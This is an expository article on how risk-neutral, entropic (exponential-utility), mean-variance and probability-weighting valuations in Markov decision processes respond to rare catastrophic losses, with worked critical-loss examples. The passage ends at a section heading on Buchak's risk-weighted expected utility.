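# Rare catastrophic losses in Markov decision processes and the risk-weighted value functions that let them decide the policy

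## Policies, returns and the expected value of a rare loss

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. At each step the agent observes its current state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action. The model dates from the 1950s. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) uses the example of a factory machine that its owner can either stop and inspect at a cost or keep running at the risk of a breakdown. MDPs are now the standard way to state problems in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards to improve its behaviour.

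The agent needs a way to rank its options. The usual measure is expected return, the average total reward over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that uses only expected return is risk-neutral. Risk-weighted value functions give bad outcomes more influence than their probability times their size. These functions differ most in how they treat enormous, very unlikely losses. Some let a one-in-a-million loss decide the choice, some multiply its influence by a fixed factor, and some ignore it. Expected return is the natural baseline for comparing them, and it responds to rare losses more than people often assume.

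### A robot and its battery

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, explains the model with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or (when the battery is low) go back and recharge. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely. If that happens, someone has to rescue the robot, which receives a reward of −3 and starts again with a full charge.

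The chapter leaves most of the numbers as symbols, so the values here are illustrative. A successful search brings in 2 cans on average, and a period of waiting brings in 1. A search that starts with a high battery leaves it low half the time, and a search that starts with a low battery drains it completely one time in ten.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the choice may be random. For example, a careful policy searches when the battery is high and recharges when it is low, while a bold policy always searches. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a particular sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return is the sum of the rewards along that trajectory, usually discounted so that a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that γ can also be read as a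 survival probability, because discounting by γ is equivalent to assuming that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the interaction would last about ten steps on average.

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from there on. Nobody has to list all the trajectories to find it, because values obey the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For the careful policy this gives two equations in two unknowns:

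v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.5 × v(high) + 0.5 × v(low)]

v(low) = 0 + 0.9 × v(high)

The solution is 13.8 for a high battery and 12.4 for a low one. For the bold policy the second line becomes

v(low) = 0.9 × [2 + 0.9 × v(low)] + 0.1 × [−3 + 0.9 × v(high)]

and the values rise to 16.5 and 15.7. The bold policy wins, because a rescue that costs 3 is not bad enough to justify the trips home.

One can search for the best policy directly by taking the maximum over actions in the equation at every state. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give the conditions (roughly, that the model is continuous and the action sets are compact) under which that equation has a unique solution and using the same rule at every step achieves it.

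If the penalty for a rescue rises above about 6.8, the ranking flips and the robot should recharge. The agent's attitude to risk has not changed. Maximizing the average return is enough to make it give up a profitable activity because of an event that happens one time in ten.

### Transition probabilities and visitation probabilities

The one-in-ten chance of a flat battery is a transition probability, the chance of a next state given the current state and action. It is a property of the environment, so the robot's policy doesn't change it. But the policy affects how often the robot searches on a low battery, and therefore how much that chance matters.

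The visitation probability of a state-action pair measures this. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition for an endless process:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^t × Pr(state s and action a at step t)

with the sum running over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor 1 − γ makes the numbers add up to 1 over all pairs, so d is the discounted share of its time that the agent spends doing a in s. For a robot that starts on a high battery, the pair "low, search" has a visitation probability of 0 under the careful policy and about 0.70 under the bold one. The transition probability is 0.1 in both cases.

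Visitation probabilities carry enough information to recover the expected return. As *An Alternating Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows, the return is the sum of each pair's reward times its discounted visits. The bold robot earns 2 on average from a search on a high battery and 1.5 from one on a low battery, so its value is (0.30 × 2 + 0.70 × 1.5) / 0.1 = 16.5, as before. (Dividing by 0.1 undoes the factor 1 − γ.)

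A catastrophe can therefore be rare because it is an unlikely result of what the agent usually does, or because the agent seldom does the thing that is likely to cause it. A theory in which people misjudge small probabilities has to specify which of these probabilities they misjudge. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, choose visitation probabilities. Their definition covers a finite number of steps T, and its normalising factor is printed upside down. The factor should be (1 − γ) / (1 − γ^T) for the probabilities to sum to 1.

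### The two-policy test case

For comparing valuations, the robot example reduces to a choice between two policies. Policy A loses c = 1 for certain. Policy B loses L with probability p = 0.000001 and nothing otherwise. Losses are written as positive numbers, so a larger L is worse. Bellman's machine presents the same choice, where policy A is the inspection and policy B is the uninspected run.

In *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis*, Howard (1989) proposed measuring medical risks in units of a one-in-a-million chance, called a microprobability, and named a one-in-a-million chance of death a micromort. By Howard's figures, people at the time faced about 270 micromorts a year from motor vehicles.

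The expected loss is c under policy A and p × L under policy B. A risk-neutral agent chooses A when pL exceeds c, or equivalently when L exceeds c/p, which is 1,000,000 with these numbers. An agent's critical loss is the value of L above which it chooses A. In an insurance example from Lee and colleagues, the premium is 15 and there is a 1% chance of losing 1,000. That loss is below the risk-neutral critical loss of 15/0.01 = 1,500, so a risk-neutral agent would go uninsured, although the paper argues that most people would buy the insurance.

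Analysts of public safety use this division in the other direction, inferring a loss from what people pay to reduce a risk. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* page, people would pay $100 on average to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying within the year, which comes to $10 million per "statistical life". Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *How to Value a Life* reports that US residents pay about $1,200 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000, or $12 million. The EPA adds that neither an individual nor a group would necessarily pay that much to prevent a particular, certain death. The ratio c/p describes a trade at small p, and applying it at large p requires a further assumption.

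An expected value includes every possible loss, however improbable. Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* applies this to safety arguments for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator in New York State. If there is a small risk of destroying the Earth, the most likely number of deaths is zero, but the expected number is the probability times about 6 billion people. That number is well below one only if the probability is far below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. One published safety bound sounds reassuring as a probability but allowed up to 120 expected deaths over ten years.

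A large enough rare loss therefore changes a risk-neutral agent's policy too, and the other valuations differ in how much smaller a loss changes theirs. The decision weight is the number by which a valuation multiplies an outcome in place of its probability. The weight ratio is the decision weight divided by the true probability, so the valuation overweights the outcome when the ratio is above 1 and underweights it when the ratio is below 1. In the test case, an agent with decision weight W pays when W × L exceeds c, so its critical loss, the size above which it pays, is c/W. A weight ratio of 100 lowers the critical loss from 1,000,000 to 10,000.

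That is a big change, but it is the same change at every p. A valuation lets rare losses *dominate* only if its critical loss grows more slowly than 1/p as p shrinks towards zero, or equivalently if p times the critical loss goes to zero. Two made-up weighting rules show the difference, again with c = 1:

| Probability p | Critical loss, weight p (risk-neutral) | Critical loss, weight 100p | Critical loss, weight √p |
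|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The two rules agree at p = 1 in 10,000. As p falls further, the agent with weight 100p stays exactly a hundred times as cautious as the risk-neutral one, while the weight ratio under √p grows without limit, from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000. If a valuation gives the loss a weight of zero, there is no critical loss, and the agent never gives up any return to avoid the loss. For some valuations the weight depends on L as well as p. The critical loss is a better measure than the weight ratio because it is still well defined in those cases.

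For valuations that depend only on the worst outcomes, let α be the fraction of outcomes included, so that α = 0.05 means the worst 5%. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use α the same way, but they work with rewards, which reverses the signs. Other authors label the same tail 0.95.

### Risk per step and risk per trajectory

In the test case p is the risk of the whole decision. An agent in an MDP may face it again at every step, and the chance that the loss strikes at least once in T steps is

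1 − (1 − p)^T

With p = 0.000001, the probability of the loss occurring within T steps is about 0.001 for T = 1,000 and about 0.63 for T = 1,000,000. A policy that is nearly safe over the shorter horizon is therefore more likely than not to end in the loss over the longer one.

In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein calculated how risk accumulated for American drivers in the 1970s. About 1 car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident. Over fifty years of driving, or 40,000 trips, the chance of a fatal accident rises to about 1 in 100, and the chance of at least one disabling injury to about 1 in 3. They assumed that accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, but neither assumption is essential. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) writes the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether as the product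 of the chances of avoiding it at each step, each conditional on no catastrophe so far, and those chances can vary with the state and the action.

Whether the accumulated risk approaches certainty depends on how the risk per step changes over time. If it stays constant, the chance of surviving forever is zero. *Survival Strategies* (2008) considers a risk that keeps falling. If each year carries 60% of the previous year's risk, the infinite future is as dangerous as 2.5 years at the starting level.

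Repetition by itself does not change a risk-neutral choice. Suppose policy A loses c at every step, while policy B loses L with probability p at every step and can suffer that loss any number of times. Over T steps the expected losses are Tc and TpL, so T cancels and the critical value of L is still c/p. Because expected value is linear in probability, evaluating a million tiny risks separately and adding the results is the same as evaluating them together. The two methods may disagree if the valuation weights probabilities nonlinearly, because it can greatly increase a probability of one in a million but barely change 0.63, the probability of at least one such loss in a million independent steps.

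### Losses with no recovery

The cancellation also relied on the agent being able to carry on after a loss. An absorbing state is one that leads only to itself and gives no further reward. The textbook chapter uses such states to mark the end of a game or a task, but they are also the natural way to model ruin. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) describes ruin as an absorbing barrier and gives the example of a gambler who loses everything and cannot return to the table. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) points out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. Such losses are a particular problem for learning algorithms. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), most of those with formal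 guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable and more or less try everything.

We can use expected value to calculate the size of an absorbing loss. Suppose the agent earns r per step while it survives and can give up c at any step to remove that step's risk p of ruin. If it always does so, its value is V = (r − c) / (1 − γ). Skipping the protection once saves c now but forfeits a future worth γV with probability p. The agent should protect itself when pγV exceeds c, or equivalently when γV exceeds c/p. This is the earlier threshold with L replaced by γV, the value of the future the agent would lose.

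Taleb and colleagues go further and treat ruin as an infinite loss, so no finite gain can justify any risk of it. The calculation above does not require this assumption, and whether unbounded stakes make sense is a separate dispute. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, the future reward lost to ruin has a finite value that depends heavily on γ. For c = 1 and p = 0.000001, a risk-neutral agent with γ = 0.99 gives up c to avoid the risk only if its reward after subtracting c is above about 10,100 per step. With γ = 0.9999, the threshold is about 100 per step. Programmers often choose γ to make learning fast or stable, but this choice also determines how much weight a permanent loss can have.

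## Exponential utility and the growing weight of large losses

In the test case, a risk-neutral agent accepts a certain loss of 1 to avoid the catastrophe only if the catastrophic loss exceeds 1,000,000. Exponential utility, the oldest risk-weighted value function for MDPs, lowers that threshold to about 14. It uses the true probabilities and changes only the weight given to losses, which grows faster than the losses themselves.

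The method is to take the exponential of the loss before averaging. For a random loss X and a number λ > 0, the entropic risk is

ρ(X) = (1/λ) × ln E[exp(λX)]

where E is the ordinary expected value. The exponential makes one large loss count for much more than several small ones with the same total. The logarithm and the division by λ then convert the average back into units of loss. The result is a certainty equivalent, the sure loss that the agent considers exactly as bad as the gamble. For example, a coin flip between losing nothing and losing 10 has an expected loss of 5, but with λ = 1 its entropic risk is 9.3. The agent would rather lose 9 for certain than flip the coin.

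*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that the logarithm does not change how the agent ranks its policies. Minimizing entropic risk is therefore the same as maximizing expected utility when a loss of X has utility −exp(λX). Economists call this function exponential utility.

*Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) introduced this criterion to MDPs and gave algorithms for finding the best policy over finite and infinite horizons. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit the paper with coining the term "risk-sensitive Markov decision process", and many authors still use "risk-sensitive" to mean entropic risk specifically.

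### The logarithmic critical loss

Policy A loses c for certain, so its entropic risk is c. Policy B loses L with probability p, so its entropic risk is

(1/λ) × ln(1 − p + p × exp(λL))

The agent chooses A when this exceeds c. Multiplying both sides by λ and taking exponentials gives 1 − p + p × exp(λL) > exp(λc), and solving for L gives the critical loss:

L* = (1/λ) × ln(1 + (exp(λc) − 1) / p)

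With λ = 1, c = 1 and p = 0.000001, this is about 14.4. The table compares it with two rules from the previous section.

| Probability p | Critical loss, risk-neutral | Critical loss, weight √p | Critical loss, entropic risk with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 9.8 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 14.4 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 19.0 |

Each time the catastrophe becomes a hundred times less likely, the risk-neutral threshold rises a hundredfold, while the entropic threshold rises by about 4.6, or ln(100). Because ln(1/p) grows much more slowly than 1/p, rare losses dominate under entropic risk, and by a wider margin than under the √p rule.

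The agent has no mistaken beliefs about how likely the catastrophe is. The true p goes into the average, where it multiplies exp(λL), and a modest increase in L is enough to make up for a very small p. When L is well above the critical loss, policy B's entropic risk is approximately

L − (1/λ) × ln(1/p)

Expected value multiplies a loss by its probability, while entropic risk subtracts an amount that depends on the probability but not on the size of the loss. With λ = 1, it subtracts 13.8 from a one-in-a-million loss, whether that loss is 100 or 1,000,000. The agent would therefore accept a certain loss of 86 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100.

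Dividing the entropic risk by L still gives a decision weight, but the weight depends on the size of the loss. The weight ratio is 1.7 for a loss of 1, about 2,200 for a loss of 10 and about 860,000 for a loss of 100. The ratio can't exceed 1/p, because the agent never values a gamble as worse than its worst outcome.

### Risk aversion and the units of loss

The parameter λ sets how risk-averse the agent is. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, note the two extremes: entropic risk approaches expected value as λ goes to zero and the worst possible outcome as λ goes to infinity. In the test case, the critical loss falls between those extremes as follows:

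| λ | Critical loss for p = 0.000001, c = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 693,147 |
| 0.0001 | 46,152 |
| 0.01 | 922 |
| 1 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 2.4 |

The first row is almost risk-neutral at its value of p, but not at much lower ones. With the same λ and a probability of 1 in 10 billion, the entropic critical loss is about 9.2 million, against 10 billion for expected value. However small λ is, the critical loss grows only with the logarithm of 1/p once p is low enough.

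λ also has units. It multiplies a loss inside an exponential, so if losses are in dollars, λ is a number per dollar. Suppose the test case is in thousands of dollars and λ = 1. The agent then pays $1,000 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing more than about $14,400. If a programmer switches the rewards to dollars and leaves λ at 1, the agent will pay the same $1,000 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,014. Nothing about the problem has changed except the label on the numbers. Su and colleagues count this dependence on scale as a serious practical limitation, along with the difficulty of saying what any particular λ means.

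The insurance example of Lee and colleagues illustrates more ordinary values. An agent with exponential utility pays the premium of 15 to avoid the 1% chance of losing 1,000 once λ exceeds roughly 0.0008, at which point λL is only about 0.8.

Moderate risk aversion may not raise the average cost much either. Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* compare controllers for a simulated system disturbed by random noise. Designing the controller with λ = 1.25 instead of λ = 0 increased the average cost from 0.320 to 0.335 and reduced the cost's entropic risk, measured at λ = 2, from 1.06 to 0.79.

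### A Bellman equation that multiplies

Adding the same loss to every outcome of a gamble raises its entropic risk by that amount. According to *Risk Sensitive Utility*, lecture notes based on the work of the control theorist Peter Whittle, only linear and exponential utilities have this property. Without discounting, an agent that has already lost 500 therefore faces the same choice as one that has lost nothing, so it can act well without tracking its past losses.

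This makes a Bellman equation possible. Let W(s) be the smallest expected value of exp(λ × total future loss) that the agent can achieve from state s, and let ℓ(s, a) be the immediate loss from action a. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so without discounting

W(s) = min over a of exp(λ × ℓ(s, a)) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × W(s′)

where the sum runs over next states s′, and W is 1 in a final state. The ordinary equation adds the immediate loss to the average future value, whereas this one multiplies by its exponential.

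Suppose that the agent faces the test case independently at each of T steps and can suffer the loss more than once. Policy A multiplies W by exp(λc) at every step, and policy B multiplies it by 1 − p + p × exp(λL). The policy with the smaller factor has the smaller W for every T, so the critical loss remains 14.4. T made no difference to the risk-neutral agent either.

In a process that never ends, W can grow without limit, and one can rank policies by how fast it grows. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues, 2022) shows how to find the growth rate for a given policy. The method multiplies each transition probability by the exponential of λ times the loss in the current state and arranges the results in a matrix. The logarithm of the matrix's largest eigenvalue is the growth rate per step.

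Discounting complicates the equation. For a loss k steps away, it has the same effect as shrinking λ to γ^k × λ. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, accordingly replace W(s′) on the right-hand side with its value for a risk parameter of γλ. With γ = 0.99, λ falls to 37% of its original value after 100 steps, so the best action in a given state can change as time passes. (The paper labels positive values of the parameter risk-seeking, but an agent that minimizes the expected exponential of its costs is risk-averse when the parameter is positive.)

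### Neurotic breakdown

The test case has a largest possible loss, so its entropic risk is finite. When losses have no upper limit, the entropic risk can be infinite even if the expected loss is small.

Suppose the chance of losing more than x is exp(−μx), where μ is the tail rate. Each extra unit of loss makes the outcome rarer by a factor of exp(−μ), but the agent counts it more heavily by a factor of exp(λ). If λ is below μ, the rarity wins and the average is finite:

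E[exp(λX)] = ∫ μ × exp(−μx) × exp(λx) dx = μ / (μ − λ)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. When λ reaches μ, the two exponentials cancel and the integral diverges. For μ = 1 the expected loss is 1. The entropic risk is 1.4 at λ = 0.5, 2.6 at λ = 0.9 and 4.7 at λ = 0.99, and from λ = 1 onwards it is infinite.

Making the loss less likely doesn't keep the average finite. If the loss occurs with probability q, the average becomes 1 − q + qμ/(μ − λ) for λ below μ, which still goes to infinity as λ approaches μ. An agent with λ = 1 therefore assigns the same infinite value to a policy that always suffers the loss and to one that suffers it one time in a million. If another policy avoids this loss entirely, the agent will accept any other finite loss to follow it. If every policy carries some chance of the loss, they all have infinite entropic risk and the criterion can't rank them.

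Control theorists call this last case neurotic breakdown. *Risk Sensitive Utility* describes it as the point where the decision maker's pessimism completely overrides what is known about the statistics. It arises when Gaussian noise disturbs a linear system and costs are quadratic, a classic problem that Jacobson first studied in 1973, according to *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model* (2021). Very large Gaussian noise is extremely rare, but the cost depends on the square of the noise, which has an exponential tail. If the cost is ½Sw² and the noise w has variance Σ, the tail rate is 1/(SΣ), and λ has to stay below it.

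Moehle (2022) points out in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* that the entropic risk can be infinite even if the loss at every step is finite. Suppose that in a one-state MDP of the kind Su and colleagues use, the agent loses 1 at every step, and the process continues with probability 0.9 after each step. The expected total loss is 10. Each additional step multiplies the probability of a run by 0.9 and its weight by exp(λ), so the entropic risk is infinite once 0.9 × exp(λ) reaches 1, at λ of about 0.105. Just below that, at λ = 0.1, the entropic risk is about 30.

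If a discount factor of γ = 0.9 replaces the random ending, the agent loses 1 at every step forever, and its discounted loss is exactly 10. Since nothing is random, the entropic risk is 10 for every λ. Interpreting γ as a survival probability therefore works for expected return but not for entropic risk. Su and colleagues warn that using a discount factor to represent random termination can lead a risk-averse agent to a very different policy.

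If γ is below 1 and the loss per step is bounded, the total discounted loss is bounded too, so breakdown cannot happen. *Risk-sensitive control for a class of diffusions with jumps* (2019) stresses that in other settings it is important to work out which values of λ are safe.

### The variance approximation

For small λ, entropic risk is close to the mean plus a penalty for variance:

ρ(X) ≈ E[X] + (λ/2) × Var(X)

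Lee and colleagues use this approximation to argue that risk-sensitive methods are badly suited to rare catastrophes. They say such events are so improbable that they hardly affect the variance of the return, so an agent that penalizes variance will underestimate them.

This is partly right. At the critical loss of 14.4, the variance in the test case is only about 0.0002, and the approximation puts policy B's entropic risk at 0.00012. The actual entropic risk is 1, more than 8,000 times as much.

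The approximation fails because it omits the later terms of a series. *On the Effects of Measurement Uncertainty in Optimal Control of Contact Interactions* (2016) gives the next term, λ²/6 times the third central moment (the average cubed deviation from the mean). For a normally distributed loss, that term and all later ones are zero, so the formula is exact. In the test case, the third term is about λL/3 times as large as the variance term. The probability p cancels out of this ratio, so making the catastrophe rarer does not improve the approximation. Its accuracy depends on λL being small, and λL is 14.4 at the critical loss.

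The average of exp(λX) equals 1 plus a sum of terms λⁿ × E[Xⁿ] / n!, one for each power n of the loss. At the critical loss, these terms add up to 1.72. The first two, which depend only on the mean and variance, contribute about 0.0001. The rest comes from higher powers of the loss, and the fourteenth contributes the most.

With λ = 1 and p = 0.000001, the two valuations of policy B compare as follows:

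| Loss L | Expected loss | Mean plus variance penalty | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0000015 | 0.0000017 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.00006 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0051 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 986 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | about 50,000,000 | 9,999,986 |

In the last row the approximation errs in the other direction and rates the gamble as worse than losing 10,000,000 for certain.

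The objection is fairer for algorithms that penalize only the mean and variance. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) argues that such methods effectively represent the limit of zero risk aversion, and that they fail to produce distinctly risk-aware policies at moderate levels of risk aversion. Variance can still reflect a rare catastrophe if the loss is big enough, because variance grows with the square of the loss. An agent using the formula above with λ = 1 has a critical loss of about 1,413, which is a hundred times the entropic figure but far below the risk-neutral 1,000,000. This critical loss grows roughly as 1/√p, so rare losses dominate here too.

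Lee and colleagues also object that exponential utility is equivalent to planning for the worst case over a set of possible models, which they consider too conservative when catastrophes are possible. This objection is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the criterion overlooks catastrophes, and it describes the test case better. They are also concerned about fat tails, where extreme losses are much more common than under a normal distribution. But if the chance of losing more than x falls only as a power of x, as in many models of fat tails, E[exp(λX)] is infinite for every λ above zero. An agent with exponential utility would then give up any finite amount to avoid such a loss, however unlikely it was.

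## Ranking outcomes and reweighting cumulative probabilities

Exponential utility keeps the true probabilities and makes large losses count for more. The valuations in this section change the probabilities instead. Psychologists and economists developed most of them to describe choices that expected utility can't explain. For example, al-Nowaihi and Dhami note in *Probability Weighting Functions* (2010) that people forced to play Russian roulette would pay much more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four. Both changes cut the chance of death by 1/6, so under expected utility they should be worth the same.

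A probability weighting function w can account for the difference. It is an increasing function from [0, 1] to [0, 1], with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The √p rule from the earlier tables is one such function. Under it, removing the last bullet reduces the weight by 0.41, while going from four bullets to three reduces it by only 0.11.

### Why separate weights fail

Replacing each probability p with w(p) and adding up the results as before can lead an agent to choose an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Suppose an agent with w(p) = √p can either lose 10 for certain or flip a coin between losing 10 and losing 9.99. Each side of the coin has a weight of √0.5, or about 0.71, so the agent values the flip as a loss of about 14.1 and chooses to lose 10 for certain, even though the flip can't turn out worse.

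That choice violates stochastic dominance. According to *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* (2001), dominance means that moving probability from one outcome to a better one always improves the evaluation. *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance* (Wakker, 1989) shows that every weighting function except w(p) = p has this problem. If w is not linear, w(p₁ + p₂) differs from w(p₁) + w(p₂) for some pair of probabilities. The agent adds the separate weights of two outcomes with these probabilities as long as the outcomes differ, even slightly. Once they are equal, they count as one outcome with weight w(p₁ + p₂), and the valuation jumps. In the coin example, raising the smaller loss from 9.99 to 10 lowers the valuation from 14.1 to 10.

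The jump can be large for rare catastrophes. Under √p, a one-in-a-million loss has a weight of 0.001. If the same catastrophe is split into 100 versions whose losses differ by pennies, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million, each version has a weight of 0.0001 and the total is 0.01. The agent now gives the catastrophe ten times as much weight, only because it was described in more detail. An MDP produces such detail automatically. Twenty coin flips have about a million possible trajectories, and if all the returns differ, the weights add up to 1,024 instead of 1.

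Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory of 1979 weighted each outcome's probability separately, so it could value a dominated option above the one that dominates it. Tversky and Kahneman note in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) that one could handle this problem by assuming that people discard obviously dominated options before they evaluate the rest. That assumption describes people's behaviour but doesn't give a programmer a usable formula.

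### Weights from ranks

In 1982 the economist John Quiggin proposed applying w to cumulative probabilities. The agent sorts the outcomes from worst to best. For each outcome it then takes the probability of doing at least that badly, takes the probability of doing strictly worse, and applies w to both. The difference is the decision weight. If L₁ is the largest loss, L₂ the next largest and so on, the weight of the loss with rank i is

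πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)

and the largest loss simply has weight w(p₁). Here is the calculation for three outcomes, again with w(p) = √p:

| Loss | Probability | Probability of losing at least this much | w of that probability | Decision weight | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.77 |

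The agent values this gamble at 0.1 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 12, compared with an expected loss of 1.8.

The weights always add up to 1, because each value of w added at one rank is subtracted at the next. The same cancellation solves the problem of the 100 versions. They occupy the 100 worst ranks, so their weights add up to w(0.000001) = 0.001. Making an outcome worse can no longer improve the valuation.

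Quiggin's theory, rank-dependent utility, combines these weights with a utility function for the outcomes. Its mathematics raised some questions, which Quiggin and Wakker settled in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* (1994) with a small change to the axioms. Menahem Yaari's dual theory of 1987 drops the utility function, so losses count at face value and w alone expresses the attitude to risk. A summary by the Experimental Economics Center (2006) gives the resulting formula as an integral. For a loss X that is never negative, it is

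∫ w(P(X > t)) dt

with t running from zero to infinity. If w(p) = p, this is the expected loss. In the test case, P(X > t) equals p for every t below L and zero after that, so policy B has a value of w(p) × L. The critical loss is therefore c/w(p).

The same weights work for simulated returns. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) sorts n sampled returns and, for losses, gives the i-th worst a weight of w(i/n) − w((i − 1)/n). With 1,000 simulated returns and w(p) = √p, the worst one gets about 32 times the weight it would have in an ordinary average.

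One could also rank the outcomes from best to worst. Wakker points out that both methods can represent the same preferences, as long as one replaces w(p) with 1 − w(1 − p) when reversing the order. But reversing the order while keeping the same function can alter the critical loss a great deal.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman combined Quiggin's weights with the psychology of their earlier theory. The result, cumulative prospect theory, measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, which is often the status quo, and ranks the gains and losses separately. Its value function, with the parameters they estimated, is

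v(gain of x) = x^0.88

v(loss of x) = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent makes each additional unit matter a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency of losses to matter more than gains of the same size. The median participant in their experiment accepted a bet with a 50% chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a gain of about $202.

For the probabilities they use

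w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

with δ = 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. This function exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks moderate and large ones. For losses, it turns 0.01 into 0.040 and 0.5 into 0.454. Rank matters too. In one of their examples, a player rolls a die and loses $5, $3 or $1 if the result is the matching odd number. Each has a probability of 0.167, but the decision weights are 0.23 for the $5 loss, 0.12 for the $3 loss and 0.10 for the $1 loss.

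An agent with these preferences insures against unlikely losses and gambles to avoid likely ones. In the experiment, 80% of choices were risk-averse when the probability of a loss was at most 10%, and 87% were risk-seeking when that probability was at least 50%.

The parameters are medians for 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, still describe 0.88 and 2.25 as commonly used values.

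With losses at face value, the function gives a one-in-a-million loss a weight of 0.0000724, and the critical loss in the test case is about 13,800. These figures are a long extrapolation. Tversky and Kahneman say that the function approximates their data well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and the smallest probability they tested was 0.01, which is 10,000 times larger than one in a million. Even at 0.01, the median participant considered a 1% chance of losing $200 equivalent to losing $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 equivalent to losing $14. At face value, those answers imply different weights, 0.015 and 0.035, for the same probability. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them.

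### Prelec's function

Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a different formula from assumptions about preferences:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

with α between 0 and 1. It crosses the diagonal at p = 1/e, or about 0.37, and overweights every probability below that.

The starting point is an old observation that the same ratio of probabilities matters much more when one of the options is certain. Someone who prefers $100,000 for certain to a coin flip for $300,000 might also prefer one chance in a million of $300,000 to two chances in a million of $100,000, even though the ratio of probabilities is 2 in both comparisons.

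The main axiom, compound invariance, says that such a pattern still holds when a player has to win several times in a row. Suppose that $10,000 for certain is as good as a 1/2 chance of $30,000, and that a 1/2 chance of $10,000 is as good as a 1/6 chance of $30,000. If the player has to win twice, each probability is squared. Let x be the sure amount that is as good as a 1/4 chance of $30,000. The axiom then requires that a 1/4 chance of x be as good as a 1/36 chance of $30,000. Together with some more technical conditions, the axiom leads to the formula above.

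Prelec plots the function with α = 0.65 down to one chance in a million, where the weight is about 0.0040, so the critical loss in the test case is only 247. Doubling the probability from one in a million to two in a million increases the weight by about 20%, compared with 61% under the Tversky and Kahneman function. As the probabilities get smaller, the increase from doubling shrinks towards zero under Prelec's function but stays at 61% under the other. An agent using Prelec's function therefore responds almost entirely to the size of an outcome when its probability is sufficiently small.

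The critical loss is 247 if the agent ranks losses from the worst upwards, as in prospect theory. If the agent instead applied the same function from the best outcome downwards, the catastrophe would have weight 1 − w(1 − p) and the critical loss would be about 7,900.

### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

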